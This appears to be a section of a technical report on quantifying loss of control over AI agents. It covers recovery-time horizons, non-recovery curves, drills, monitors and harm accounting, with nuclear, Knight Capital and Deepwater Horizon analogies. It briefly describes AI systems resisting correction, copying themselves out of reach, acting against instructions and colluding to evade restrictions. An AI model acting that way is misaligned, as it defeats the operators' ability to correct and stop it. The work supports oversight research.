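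It is better to set the limit in hours, and shorten it as AI systems become more capable, than to set it in units of work such as *agent-hours*, the number of running copies multiplied by the hours they run. One copy would reach a limit of 72 agent-hours after three days, while 4,000 copies would reach it in about 65 seconds, so agent-hours follow the possible damage more closely. But responders often can't count the copies, and they work in ordinary hours. The time a judge takes to sign an order, or a fuel tank takes to run out, doesn't depend on how capable the AI system is.

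Shortening the horizon makes results harder to compare from year to year. Suppose a company recovers from five losses of control in 2027, after 5, 10, 20, 30 and 50 hours, and the same happens in 2028. If the horizon falls from 72 hours to 12 between the two years, the number of irrecoverable losses rises from zero to three, although the company has done no worse. Anyone who saw only the totals would think control had deteriorated.

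If the company has kept its recovery times, it can recalculate the 2027 total with the 12-hour horizon and get three as well. The same recalculation works for any shorter horizon, but it may not work for a longer one, because the company may have stopped tracking a loss once the old limit passed. Assessors should therefore follow every loss until it ends, whatever the current horizon, and report at least one year under both the old limit and the new one. They should also fix the dates and method of revision in advance, or each revision will give developers another chance to argue for a longer horizon.

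The horizon can become too short to be useful. If the window for preventing harm falls to 20 minutes and people need an hour to respond, nearly every loss will be irrecoverable, and we can no longer tell a well-run company from a careless one by counting irrecoverable losses. Only automatic responses could meet such a deadline. Gruetzemacher compares them to rules that halt stock trading when prices fall rapidly and to systems that shut down a reactor when it exceeds its safety limits.

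## Calculating how the result changes with the horizon

With a horizon in place, an assessor can estimate how often losses of control will outlast it. The estimate needs the number of losses expected in a year, λ (lambda), and the *non-recovery curve*, S(T), which is the probability that a loss of control, once it has begun, lasts longer than T. The yearly frequency of irrecoverable losses is then

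F(T) = λ × S(T)

In the warehouse event tree, λ was 0.2 failed stop commands a year and S(72 hours) was 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.05. F(72 hours) was therefore 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.01 irrecoverable losses a year, which is one a century.

S(T) depends on which losses a company notices. Suppose a company records four losses a year, of which one in ten lasts longer than 72 hours. It then installs better monitoring and finds another sixteen losses a year that end within minutes. S(72 hours) falls from 0.1 to 0.02, although nobody recovers any faster. F(72 hours) stays at 0.4 a year, because the rise in λ from 4 to 20 offsets the fall in S. F(T) is therefore the better figure for comparing companies whose monitoring differs.

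### Two systems that change places

Hardly any data exist from which to draw S(T) for AI systems, so the formula below is an illustration and not an established standard:

S(T) = p + (1 − p)e^(−T/τ)

The *never-recovered share*, p, is the fraction of losses from which control would never return. The other losses all end eventually, with a mean recovery time of τ (tau). If the chance of regaining control in the next hour stays constant, the term e^(−T/τ) is the share of these other losses still going on after T. With τ at 12 hours, 13.5% of them are still going on after 24 hours and 0.25% after 72 hours.

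In an invented example, system A has a p of 0.02 and a τ of 12 hours, and system B has a p of 0.001 and a τ of 48 hours.

| Horizon | S(T) for system A | S(T) for system B |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 0.153 | 0.607 |
| 72 hours | 0.022 | 0.224 |
| 7 days | 0.020 | 0.031 |
| 30 days | 0.020 | 0.001 |

If operators lose control of both systems equally often, A looks four times safer than B at 24 hours and ten times safer at 72 hours, but B looks twenty times safer at 30 days. The curves cross at about 190 hours, just under eight days. A's operators regain control quickly after most losses, but one loss in fifty is permanent. B's operators are slow, perhaps because they need approval from several authorities, but they almost always regain control.

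The choice of horizon can therefore reverse a ranking. A regulator who did the arithmetic correctly would prefer A at a three-day horizon and B at a one-month horizon.

The losses that count as irrecoverable at 72 hours also differ between the two systems. In A, 89% of them will never end. In B, fewer than 0.5% will never end, and the rest last another two days on average.

If the systems lose control at different rates, the ranking can reverse twice. Suppose A loses control four times a year and B once.

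| Horizon | Irrecoverable losses a year, system A | Irrecoverable losses a year, system B |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 1.52 | 0.78 |
| 72 hours | 0.090 | 0.224 |
| 30 days | 0.080 | 0.001 |

B has fewer irrecoverable losses at horizons up to about a day, A has fewer between one and five days, and B has fewer again at longer horizons.

τ matters most at short horizons and p at long ones. Halving A's τ to 6 hours cuts S(24 hours) from 0.153 to 0.038 but leaves S(30 days) at 0.020. Doubling A's p to 0.04 raises S(24 hours) only to 0.170 but doubles S(30 days). An assessor therefore can't learn much about p from the first day. Even with τ known exactly, they would need well over a thousand recorded losses to tell from S(24 hours) alone whether p was 0.02 or 0.001.

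### A reactor study beyond 24 hours

Nuclear engineers have tested how much their customary time limit matters. AREVA and EDF's *PCSR* (2012), a safety report on the EPR reactor design for the United Kingdom, checks for a "cliff edge", a sudden rise in risk when an accident lasts longer than 24 hours. The check covers the loss of all power from the grid and the loss of the heat sink (the outside water that carries away the reactor's heat), both of which might well last longer than 24 hours.

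For the heat sink, the engineers assumed an average recovery time of 30 hours and multiplied the frequency of such losses by e^(−t/30). This is the formula for S(T) with τ at 30 hours and p at zero. They then studied an outage of 100 hours, which about 3.6% of losses would reach. For the grid they didn't use a curve. They took the frequency of outages lasting 192 hours, or eight days, from experience in France. (The published version leaves out both frequencies as commercially confidential.)

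| Case | Core damage per year of reactor operation |
|---|---|
| Base case, all events studied | 7.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Loss of grid power for 192 hours | 9.34 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Loss of heat sink for 100 hours | 1.36 × 10⁻⁸ |

The long power cut comes to about 13% of the base case and the long loss of the heat sink to about 2%. AREVA and EDF judged both figures acceptable. They did not add them to the base case, and doing so would be a mistake because the calculations follow different rules. The 192-hour figure allows for repairs to the diesel generators, whereas the base case assumes that failed equipment is not repaired. The base case also already includes shorter losses of power and of the heat sink, so a sum might count some accidents twice.

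Allowing for repairs can change a result considerably. In a separate test, the engineers assumed that repairing a main diesel generator takes ten hours on average and gave operators a more realistic time to start the backup generators. Together, the two changes cut the estimated frequency of one type of radioactive release by 43%. Even giving operators 35 minutes instead of 30 to begin one emergency cooling procedure lowered the estimated frequency of core damage by 6%.

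Setting p to zero is reasonable for a reactor, because rivers and power grids nearly always come back, but the assumption matters more as the horizon grows. If one heat sink loss in a hundred never ended, the share still going on after 100 hours would rise from 3.6% to 4.5%, while the share after 192 hours would rise about sevenfold, from 0.17% to 1.2%. People disagree about whether control over AI systems always returns, and an assessor who used the reactor formula unchanged would be assuming that it does.

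### Where recovery estimates come from

Tyrväinen and colleagues describe three ways to estimate how long a repair or recovery takes: asking experts, fitting a curve to records, and modelling each step of the response.

Expert judgement is the only option when there are no records, and it needs a careful procedure because people make systematic errors when they estimate probabilities. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) have experts make individual estimates, then discuss and revise them before the estimates are combined. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies in that range. To test whether reviewers pay attention, the researchers showed a cybersecurity specialist twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasoning, and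 the specialist objected to all three.

That is encouraging, but it is one person in a field with decades of incidents to learn from. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop of 22 specialists, where participants pointed out that few people know both AI and the relevant kind of risk well. Some researchers therefore use language models as simulated experts. Jackson and colleagues warn that this is circular, since the estimates come from the same kind of system being assessed. The problem would be especially awkward for recovery times, because the assessor would be asking an AI system how long people would need to regain control of one.

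Fitting a curve to records replaces some of this judgement, but choosing the curve also takes judgement. Analysts often use the lognormal curve for human work, because maintenance times tend to follow it. It allows for more very long jobs than the exponential curve in the formula for S(T). Suppose the recovery times on record have a mean of 12 hours and a median of 8.3 hours, and both curves fit. At 72 hours, the exponential curve leaves 0.25% of losses still going on and the lognormal curve 0.6%. At one week, the exponential curve leaves one in 1.2 million and the lognormal curve about one in 4,500. An assessor would hardly notice the difference in the first few days, where nearly all the data lie.

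The records also have to come from similar cases. Tyrväinen and colleagues report guidance against using repair times from normal operation to predict repairs during an accident, because staff work under different pressure. They add that repair time can depend heavily on what failed, so it may be better to separate faults that staff can fix quickly from those that usually take long. For AI, this would mean separate curves for an agent on a company's own servers and one that has copied itself elsewhere.

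An assessor who models each step treats recovery as a project whose tasks depend on one another. To stop the warehouse agent, the staff might need 10 hours to trace its copies and 20 hours to obtain a court order, and the hosting company might then need 5 hours to act. If the staff can't apply for the order until they have traced the copies, recovery takes 35 hours, but if they can do both at once, it takes 25. By drawing random durations for each task thousands of times, a computer can turn the plan into a curve showing the chance of recovery within any given time. This works only if the plan includes the right tasks, and analysts can't list the steps of a repair before they know what has broken. For this reason, the NRC advises against using human reliability methods to estimate the chance of a successful repair, unless the job is as simple as changing a fuse.

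Methods that put most of the weight on available time can also produce implausibly small chances of failure when people have many hours. Tyrväinen and colleagues note that British analysts therefore don't normally let the estimated probability of human error fall below one in 100,000, or one in 10 million in the best conditions with more than 12 hours available. Similarly, S(T) can't fall below the never-recovered share p. However, the British limits are for trained staff working on equipment that doesn't oppose them, so they don't indicate how high p should be for AI.

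### Incidents that are still open

Some losses of control will still be ongoing when an assessor collects the records. Statisticians call these cases *censored*, meaning the recovery time is known only to be longer than the time that has passed so far.

Suppose a company has recorded eight losses. Five ended, after 5, 10, 20, 30 and 60 hours. The other three are still open after 15, 40 and 200 hours. If the assessor leaves out the open cases, every remaining loss ended within 72 hours, so S(72 hours) is zero. If the assessor treats all three open cases as lasting longer than 72 hours, S(72 hours) is 3/8, or 0.375, although the one that has been open for 15 hours may well end before 72 hours.

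The usual solution in medical research is the Kaplan–Meier method, which uses each case for as long as anyone has observed it. At each recovery, the assessor works out what fraction of the losses still under observation did not end, and multiplies these fractions together. At 5 hours, seven of eight losses continue, and at 10 hours, six of seven. The loss observed for only 15 hours then drops out, so five remain at 20 hours and four of them continue. At 30 hours three of four continue. The loss observed for 40 hours drops out next, and at 60 hours one of the remaining two continues. The result is

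S(72 hours) = 7/8 × 6/7 × 4/5 × 3/4 × 1/2 = 0.225

The method assumes that the cases dropping out are no harder to recover from than the rest. That is plausible if a case drops out only because it began recently. The assumption fails if the company stopped observing a loss because it seemed hopeless, since the hardest cases would then be missing from the data and S(T) would be too low.

Eight cases are far too few to determine p, even when open cases are treated correctly. The 200-hour loss might never end, or it might be a slow recovery that needs another week. An assessor fitting the formula could explain it with either a positive p or a larger τ.

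### Drills with systems that do not resist

The most precise recovery times for AI agents come from systems that did not try to avoid correction. *MTTR-A* (Barak Or, 2025) adapts a standard engineering measure, mean time to recovery, to groups of AI agents. In 200 simulated runs, agents searched a collection of news articles, and the software flagged a fault when the best match was poor or, occasionally, at random. It then applied one of four remedies, such as retrying the tool or waiting for simulated human approval. The median recovery took 6.21 seconds, and 90% took less than 10.73 seconds. Runs that waited for approval had a median of about 12 seconds.

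All 200 faults ended in recovery. The calculation used for patients whose hearts did not restart would therefore put p below about 1.8%. But that limit applies only to faults like these, where Or had programmed the remedies' delays in advance. The study usefully splits recovery into detecting a fault, deciding what to do and doing it, but it provides no evidence of how long any of these would take against an agent that hides the fault or undoes the remedy.

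A company's own drills have the same limitation. They could probably give a fair estimate of how long it takes to end an accidental loss of control, which Gruetzemacher expects to stop once responders break the connection between the systems involved. But a system that works against its operators may switch to another connection.

A small number of resisting systems can determine the result. Suppose drills give a mean recovery time of 2 hours and no permanent losses. The formula then gives an S(72 hours) of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is effectively zero. Now suppose that one real loss in a hundred involves a resisting system, and that half of those losses last longer than 72 hours. S(72 hours) is then 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005. Almost all irrecoverable losses would involve resisting systems, which the drills never included, so running ten times as many drills would not change the estimate.

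Companies could make drills more informative by having a team of people, or another AI system instructed to resist, play the agent. This would test whether the responders can cope with an opponent that adapts. The results would still depend on the opponent's skill, and a system more capable than the team playing it could take longer to stop.

### When recovery gets harder with time

The exponential term in S(T) assumes that operators are as likely to regain control in the hundredth hour as in the first. That chance might fall over time if the AI system gains copies, money or access. The blog post *dynamical models of ai governability*, from the AI research group EleutherAI, describes another way the chance could fall, in which people depend on AI assistance to keep their oversight up to date. If they fall behind, they lose the tools they were relying on to catch up, and the loss of control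 becomes stable.

Suppose that the rate of recovery at onset is 1/12 per hour, as it is for a loss with a τ of 12 hours, and that p is zero. The table compares the results if the rate then stays constant, if it halves every day, and if it falls more and more slowly, to half its initial value after one day, a third after two days and a quarter after three.

| Horizon | S(T), constant rate | S(T), rate halves every day | S(T), rate falls ever more slowly |
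|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 0.135 | 0.236 | 0.250 |
| 72 hours | 0.002 | 0.080 | 0.063 |
| 7 days | 0.000001 | 0.057 | 0.016 |
| 30 days | practically 0 | 0.056 | 0.001 |

If the recovery rate halves every day, about 5.6% of losses never end. Operators always have some chance of succeeding in the next hour, but that chance shrinks too fast to make eventual recovery certain. Some losses can therefore become permanent even if every loss was recoverable at onset.

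With the more slowly falling rate, every loss ends eventually. But for the first three days, this curve stays close to the one that levels off at 5.6%, and an assessor would need hundreds of records to tell them apart at 72 hours. At 30 days, they differ by a factor of more than fifty. A one-month estimate based on three days of data therefore depends almost entirely on an assumption about how recovery changes with time.

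The rate of regaining control can fall in the records even if individual losses don't get harder to reverse. For system A, the chance of regaining control in the next hour falls from about 8% at onset to 0.9% at hour 72 because most of the losses that can end have already ended. To find out whether individual losses get harder to reverse, assessors would have to follow single incidents and record, for example, whether the number of copies is growing. The rate could also rise as governments join the response or obtain emergency powers, and S(T) would then fall faster than the formula predicts.

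### Quantitative risk models for AI in 2025 and 2026

Researchers made progress in 2025 and 2026 on quantifying AI risk, but mostly on the likelihood and size of harm. Murray and colleagues calculate risk by multiplying the frequency of the events that start a harmful sequence, the probability that the whole sequence occurs, and the size of the harm. They intend the method to cover loss of control, but have tested it mainly on cyberattacks. Recovery time is not one of the three terms. An assessor could include it by making "control has not returned within T" a step in the sequence, but would then need an estimate of S(T) from another source.

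In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) recommend estimating likelihoods in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, rather than as precise values when a risk is new or very rare. They argue that standard calculations of the average time between failures are inadequate for systems that can discover new ways to fail. The same objection applies to a constant τ. Broad bands would also prevent some unjustified rankings. At 24 hours, the formula makes system A look four times safer than system B, but both would fall in a band from 0.1 to 1.

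According to Jackson and colleagues, most current risk models are static. They describe one likely attack against defenders who do not change, whereas real attacks can last for weeks while both sides adapt. Adding time to the models is technically feasible but greatly increases the number of quantities to estimate. Most models also treat their parameters as independent. Ten parameters form 45 pairs that might be related, and modelling all of them could introduce more uncertainty than it removes.

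One proposal from the workshop was to use several models and check whether their results agree, because models with different totals may still rank the possible safeguards in the same order. Such agreement is reassuring only if it holds at more than one horizon. Two models that both used a 24-hour horizon would rank A as safer than B, even though A was more likely to be out of control after a month.

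*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) may help to estimate λ. It describes a score meant to predict loss of control before it happens. Since nobody can safely cause a real loss, the study put 13 advanced models through simulated scenarios, which included hidden pursuit of other goals and cooperation between AI systems to get round restrictions. The score correlated strongly with how often each model failed (r = 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match). It concerns how close a system is to a loss of control, not how long people would take to end one.

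The model that comes closest to estimating recovery times is by Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*. They propose a monitor that rates the risk from an AI system's data, hardware and models, and restricts their use when a rating exceeds its limit. They prove that the expected time from the start of a dangerous change until the ratings are acceptable again is at most

Δ/c + V/(αη − ε)

Time is measured in monitoring cycles, and detection takes at most Δ/c cycles on average. V measures how far the ratings are expected to exceed their limits at detection, and η is how much excess still counts as safe. In each cycle, the restrictions remove a fraction α of the excess, while random changes can add as much as ε. With invented values of V = 0.5, α = 0.2, η = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the time after detection is at most 50 cycles on average. This maximum rises to 250 cycles if ε is 0.018, and the proof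 gives no maximum if ε reaches 0.02.

Banerjee and Raju also derive a limit that resembles a non-recovery curve. The chance that containment after detection takes more than ten times the limit on the average time is at most 10%, so in the first example at most one case in ten would take over 500 cycles. But the proof assumes that the restrictions work from the moment of detection, which makes containment certain and amounts to setting p at zero. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that the assumptions are strong and that users would have to verify them for each application. Containment here also means that risk ratings are acceptable, which doesn't show that a stop command would work.

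No published model appears to estimate S(T) for a loss of control over an AI system, and the evidence needed to build one is scarce. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls the evidence on how well safeguards for the most advanced AI work "severely limited". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is, and recommends trying to quantify the chance that each promising control strategy succeeds. Any such estimate would need a time limit, because a strategy that regains control in 90% of cases within a month might do so in only 30% within a day.

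Numerical limits are nevertheless beginning to appear. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, which requires the probability of harm from an AI agent's scheming to be less than 1 in 40,000. If a regulator instead used that number as a yearly limit on irrecoverable losses of control, how strict the limit was would depend on the horizon. At a 24-hour horizon, operators could lose control of system A no more than about once in 6,100 years, and of system B once in 24,000 years. At 30 days, the figures would be once in 800 years for A and once in 40 years for B.

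### What to report

A workable rule, again an illustration, is to report S(T) at several horizons, together with λ, the assumed value of p and the evidence for that value. The report should also give the hold period and the rule for onset, since changing either can change every other figure. For system A, with invented evidence, it might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Losses of control a year, λ | 4 |
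| Onset and hold period | Actual loss of control; 24 hours |
| S(T) at 24 hours, 72 hours, 7 days and 30 days | 0.153, 0.022, 0.020, 0.020 |
| Assumed never-recovered share, p | 0.02 |
| Evidence for p | 50 recorded losses, of which one is still open after six months; no drills with a resisting system |

Readers most need the last row, and a company is most likely to leave it out. One apparently permanent loss in 50 is consistent with a p of 0.02, but a standard statistical calculation shows that it is also consistent with any value from about 0.0005 to 0.11. At a 30-day horizon, the frequency of irrecoverable losses could therefore be anywhere from 0.002 to 0.43 a year, more than a two-hundredfold difference. The range at 24 hours is much narrower, from about 0.54 to 0.91 a year if τ is 12 hours.

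An assessor with no evidence about p can still continue the curve past the longest time over which anyone has followed a loss. The assessor can draw two lines, one with p at zero and one with p at the highest value that the evidence allows, and mark where the observations stop. This is more useful than ending the curve there, which would be honest but would leave a regulator who has to decide about a 30-day horizon without an answer.

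## Counting cases where control returns late or harm comes early

A recovery deadline measures only time, so it can class a disaster as recovered and a nuisance as irrecoverable. Three invented incidents, judged at a 72-hour horizon, show how:

- An agent that trades electricity for a utility stops obeying its operators. They shut it down after 6 hours, but by then it has done $2 billion of damage.
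- An agent that answers guests' emails for a hotel chain starts granting refunds that nobody approved, from servers the chain can't reach. The refunds cost $100,000 a day. Staff regain control after 40 days, when the total is $4 million.
- An agent that runs the tanks at a chemical plant opens the wrong valve and ignores commands to close it. Staff shut it down after 10 hours, when the damage stands at $1 million. But solvent has reached the groundwater, and for the next ten years it costs nearby towns $20 million a year.

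Under the deadline, only the hotel's loss of control counts as irrecoverable. Yet the electricity agent did 500 times as much damage as the hotel agent, and did it 80,000 times as fast. At the chemical plant, nearly all the harm came after the staff had regained control.

These verdicts are correct about control, but they mislead anyone who reads "irrecoverable" as a measure of severity. A regulator who attached the heaviest duties to incidents classed as irrecoverable would investigate the hotel chain but not the utility.

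The chemical plant example also raises the question of what counts as part of an AI system. The solvent is not part of the agent, but the agent could also have left behind a short program that kept reopening the valve. That program is not a copy of the agent, so under a strict reading the staff have control as soon as they stop the agent, even if they can't stop the program. A more sensible rule, again as an illustration, would treat any program the agent started as part of the system for as long as that program runs.

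### Grading losses by severity and persistence

Stix and colleagues, mostly from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to capture both how large a loss of control is and how hard it is to end. *Severity* is how many people an event affects and how badly. *Persistence* is how hard it is both to prevent the AI system from taking further harmful actions and to interrupt the harmful process it has already started. They compare this to stopping a row of dominoes halfway, without standing the fallen ones up again. Persistence therefore covers the difficulty of stopping the solvent from spreading, which the recovery time R leaves out, but not the work of cleaning water that is already polluted.

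To find out what people mean by loss of control, the researchers reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies, and applied three filters. First, a work had to contain a scenario, meaning a detailed story or argument about how an AI system could cause a certain outcome. Second, the scenario had to fit at least one of four official definitions, from the EU's code, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus. Forty scenarios passed both filters. Third, the outcome had to be concrete enough to estimate its economic cost, which left 12. The researchers found existing estimates of similar events for six of these and made rough calculations for the other six.

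Of the 12 scenarios, four end in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics and two in the disruption of critical infrastructure. The other four involve a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and the manipulation of people. Stix and colleagues sort such events into three degrees of loss of control.

| Degree | Meaning | Range | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, easy to contain | Below about $1.4 billion | 0 |
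| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult but possible to contain | From $1.4 billion up to existential catastrophe | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent harm, such as extinction | Existential catastrophe | 4 |

The lower boundary comes from a 2011 assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. Adjusted for inflation, that is about $1.4 billion. The same assessment used $100 million for floods, earthquakes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, and using that threshold instead would have lowered the boundary by a factor of ten.

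Stix and colleagues do not regard deviations as losses of control. Their examples are a coding system that deleted a company's database despite instructions to change nothing, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase when the user had asked only for the cheapest option. They argue that none of the concrete scenarios in the literature is this minor. This is weak evidence, because people who write scenarios about AI tend to choose disasters. The cost filter may also have distorted the sample, since extinction is unusually easy to price, as the researchers point out. They accept that some deviations may be early warnings of something worse.

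They plot the 12 scenarios on a scale from 0 to 100, using the formula

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

The top of the scale corresponds to $550 trillion. The electricity agent scores 63, just above the boundary at 62, so it counts as a bounded loss of control. The chemical plant scores 56 and the hotel 45, so both are deviations. This scale ranks the cases by severity far better than the deadline does.

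The ranking by persistence doesn't work. The scenarios contain too little detail to estimate persistence separately, so Stix and colleagues use the same cost figure for both axes. The electricity agent, which was out of control for 6 hours, therefore scores 63 for persistence, while the hotel agent, which was out of control for 40 days, scores 45.

Stix and colleagues defend the method by citing evidence that longer blackouts, heatwaves and recessions cost more than shorter ones. That evidence compares events of the same kind, so it doesn't show that an expensive event of one kind lasted longer than a cheap event of another. Stix and colleagues grant that cost may be an imperfect measure and invite others to improve on it. As it stands, the plot can't show how harm depends on duration, and it can't represent a loss of control that costs little but lasts for years.

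An assessor working from real incidents could measure the persistence axis in time instead. Each component would need its own figure. For the chemical plant, these would be 10 hours to stop the agent and 10 years for the solvent to stop doing harm.

### Large releases and early releases

American nuclear regulators pay particular attention to a *large early release* of radioactive material, a measure that combines size with time. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) explains that a release is early if it happens before evacuation and other protective measures outside the plant have taken effect, so that people nearby could soon fall ill or die from radiation. This definition doesn't specify a number of hours, but an older US study used fixed time limits to classify failures of the containment building as early. The limit was two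 hours after the core broke through the reactor vessel for one type of reactor, and a few minutes for another.

Their figures for three well-known accidents show how size and timing can come apart.

| Accident | Start of release | Start of evacuation | Iodine-131 released (terabecquerels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | 3 hours | 54 hours | 0.55 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Almost at once | 10.5 hours | 1,200,000 |
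| Fukushima, 2011 | 15 to 109 hours, depending on the reactor | 6 hours | 130,000 |

Siu and colleagues count only Chernobyl's radioactive release as both large and early, and even that took some judgement. Three Mile Island's release came before any evacuation but was tiny, and Fukushima's was huge but came hours after evacuation had begun. Nobody outside the Chernobyl plant died of acute radiation effects despite the delayed evacuation, so the classification rests on the potential for such deaths.

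The NRC's *An Approach for Estimating the Frequencies of Various Containment Failure Modes* (2004) describes the measure as a proxy for the risk of early deaths. It doesn't measure total harm, since it leaves out Fukushima. The time condition also depends on circumstances. A late failure of the containment can count if an earthquake or high winds would hinder an evacuation. If operators damaged the core of a shut-down reactor by misdiagnosing a fault, the analyst should assume that nobody was evacuated in time.

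The time condition makes a large difference to the results. EDF and AREVA's *PSA Discussion and Conclusions* (2012), the part of the EPR safety report that also contains the study of long outages, defines a large release as more than 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137. (Fukushima released about 110 times as much.)

| Outcome | Frequency per year of reactor operation |
|---|---|
| Core damage | 7.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
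| Large release | 7.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Large early release | 4.1 × 10⁻⁸ |

Counting only early releases excludes 47% of the large releases. Late containment failures are the biggest single contributor to large releases, so an engineer who read only the last row could overlook the main way this reactor would contaminate its surroundings. EDF and AREVA avoid this by publishing both figures.

They also multiply each kind of accident's frequency by the amount of caesium it would release. By that measure, accidents in the spent-fuel pool account for about 86% of the risk, although fuel damage there is some 270 times less likely than damage to the core. Someone deciding where to spend money on safety could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same report, depending on whether they cared about how often accidents happen or how much caesium is released.

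An assessor of AI systems could borrow this idea and define harm as early if it occurs before people can act to protect against it. Harm from the electricity agent would be early if it occurred before the market operator could suspend trading. A recovery deadline, by contrast, counts a loss of control because people regained control too late. Anyone who combines the two conditions needs to specify whether a time limit applies to the harm or to the recovery.

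### Knight Capital and the Deepwater Horizon

Two accidents that did not involve AI show that recovery time can be a poor guide to harm. On 1 August 2012, trading software at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, began sending unintended orders to the market. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US markets regulator, traces the fault to a technician who had installed new code on seven servers but missed the eighth. Old code on that server kept placing orders without registering that customers' orders had already been filled. In about 45 minutes, the software sent millions of orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and Knight traded more than 397 million shares.

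Knight's staff tried to fix the fault while the system was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old code there as well and made matters worse. The SEC found that the staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The SEC describes no failed attempt to disconnect, so whether Knight had lost control in the strict sense or simply failed to use it is debatable.

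When the orders stopped, Knight had unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, split almost evenly between shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning them. It eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions. Some of that loss may have come after the software stopped, because share prices kept moving while Knight still held the positions. The incident counts as recovered even with a one-hour horizon.

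On the evening of 20 April 2010, an oil well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, and the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed eleven workers. *Stopping the Spill*, a draft staff paper from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, reports that on 23 April a Coast Guard admiral said the safety valves on the seabed appeared to have sealed the well, but gave no guarantee. By mid-afternoon that day, underwater vehicles had found oil leaking from a broken pipe. An assessor who accepted the admiral's statement would have recorded a recovery hours before a 72-hour deadline expired that evening. A hold period of one day would have left time to discover the mistake.

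BP stopped the flow after 87 days, and the government declared the well "dead" on 19 September, five months after the blowout. Before closing the new cap, engineers planned a test of 6 to 48 hours to watch for signs that oil was escaping sideways into the rock. The test served much the same purpose as a hold period.

At a 72-hour horizon, the spill counts as irrecoverable. But the horizon could reasonably have been much longer. Experts told the commission's staff that the only accepted method likely to work was to drill a second well into the first, and a BP executive had expected that to take about 100 days. With a horizon based on that estimate, the largest marine oil spill in American history would have counted as recovered.

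| | Knight Capital | Deepwater Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the orders or the oil stopped | About 45 minutes | 87 days |
| Harm | More than $460 million | Eleven deaths and tens of billions of dollars |
| At a 72-hour horizon | Recovered | Irrecoverable |
| At a 100-day horizon | Recovered | Recovered |

The estimate of tens of billions comes from the National Commission's report of January 2011, which warned that the environmental effects of oil spills play out over decades. Later research supports this. *Slow recovery of Barataria Bay dolphin health* (2017) found that dolphins still had lung disease and an impaired stress response in 2013 and 2014, three to four years after BP capped the well. The National Marine Mammal Foundation's *Dolphins will recover in an estimated 40 years from Deepwater Horizon spill* estimates that full recovery will take decades. The US Environmental Protection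 Agency's page on its legal action, *Deepwater Horizon*, lists a $5.5 billion penalty for BP and up to $8.8 billion more for damage to natural resources.

BP also reduced the harm before it regained control of the well. About 4 million barrels of oil flowed out, but ships collected 810,000 of them, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill*, so about a fifth of the oil never entered the Gulf. A recovery deadline doesn't measure this reduction. It also wouldn't measure the harm prevented if responders cut an AI agent off from a company's bank accounts on the first day but needed another month to stop it.

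A deadline can even reward dangerous haste. BP delayed its first attempts to close the valves by about 20 hours. A superintendent at the company that owned the rig said one reason was fear that the pressure would force oil out into the rock. In July, officials postponed the test of the cap by a day after Exxon and Shell raised new concerns. Government scientists had calculated that about 100,000 barrels escaping sideways could open a path to the sea floor, after which closing the top of the well might not have stopped the spill. A team judged only on whether it had control within 72 hours would have a reason to skip such checks as the deadline approached.

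### Adding up the harm

The obvious alternative to timing the loss is to add up the damage. *Accumulated harm*, H, is all the harm from onset onwards, including harm that continues after control returns. As a formula, which is an illustration and not an established standard,

H = ∫₀ᴿ d(t) dt + A

Here d(t) is the harm rate, such as dollars of damage per hour, at time t after onset. The integral is the total harm until control returns at time R, and A is the harm after that. For the hotel, the integral is $100,000 a day for 40 days, or $4 million, and A is zero. For the chemical plant, the integral is $1 million and A is $200 million.

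The benefit of a faster recovery depends on how the rate of harm changes over time. Suppose three agents do damage in different ways, and their operators regain control after five or ten days.

| Pattern of damage | Harm if control returns after 5 days | Harm if control returns after 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million every day | $5 million | $10 million |
| $1 million on the first day, doubling daily | $31 million | $1,023 million |
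| $10 million on the first day, then nothing | $10 million | $10 million |

Cutting the recovery time from ten days to five prevents half the damage if an agent causes harm at a constant rate, 97% if the rate doubles daily, and none if all the harm comes on the first day. A recovery deadline does not distinguish between these agents. It is most useful when damage grows with time, which is likely for a system that gains copies, money or access, and least useful when the harm comes early, as with Knight's software.

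To forecast the average harm before recovery, an assessor would also weight the harm rate at each hour by S(t), the chance that the loss of control is still continuing. This assumes that longer losses do harm at the same rate as shorter ones, but responders may end the most harmful ones first.

Measuring accumulated harm still requires a time limit. If control never returns, the total may keep growing forever. The choice of limit can also reverse a ranking of cases. Forty days after onset, the hotel's loss of control has cost $4 million and the chemical plant's about $3.2 million. After ten years, the hotel's total is still $4 million, but the plant's is $201 million.

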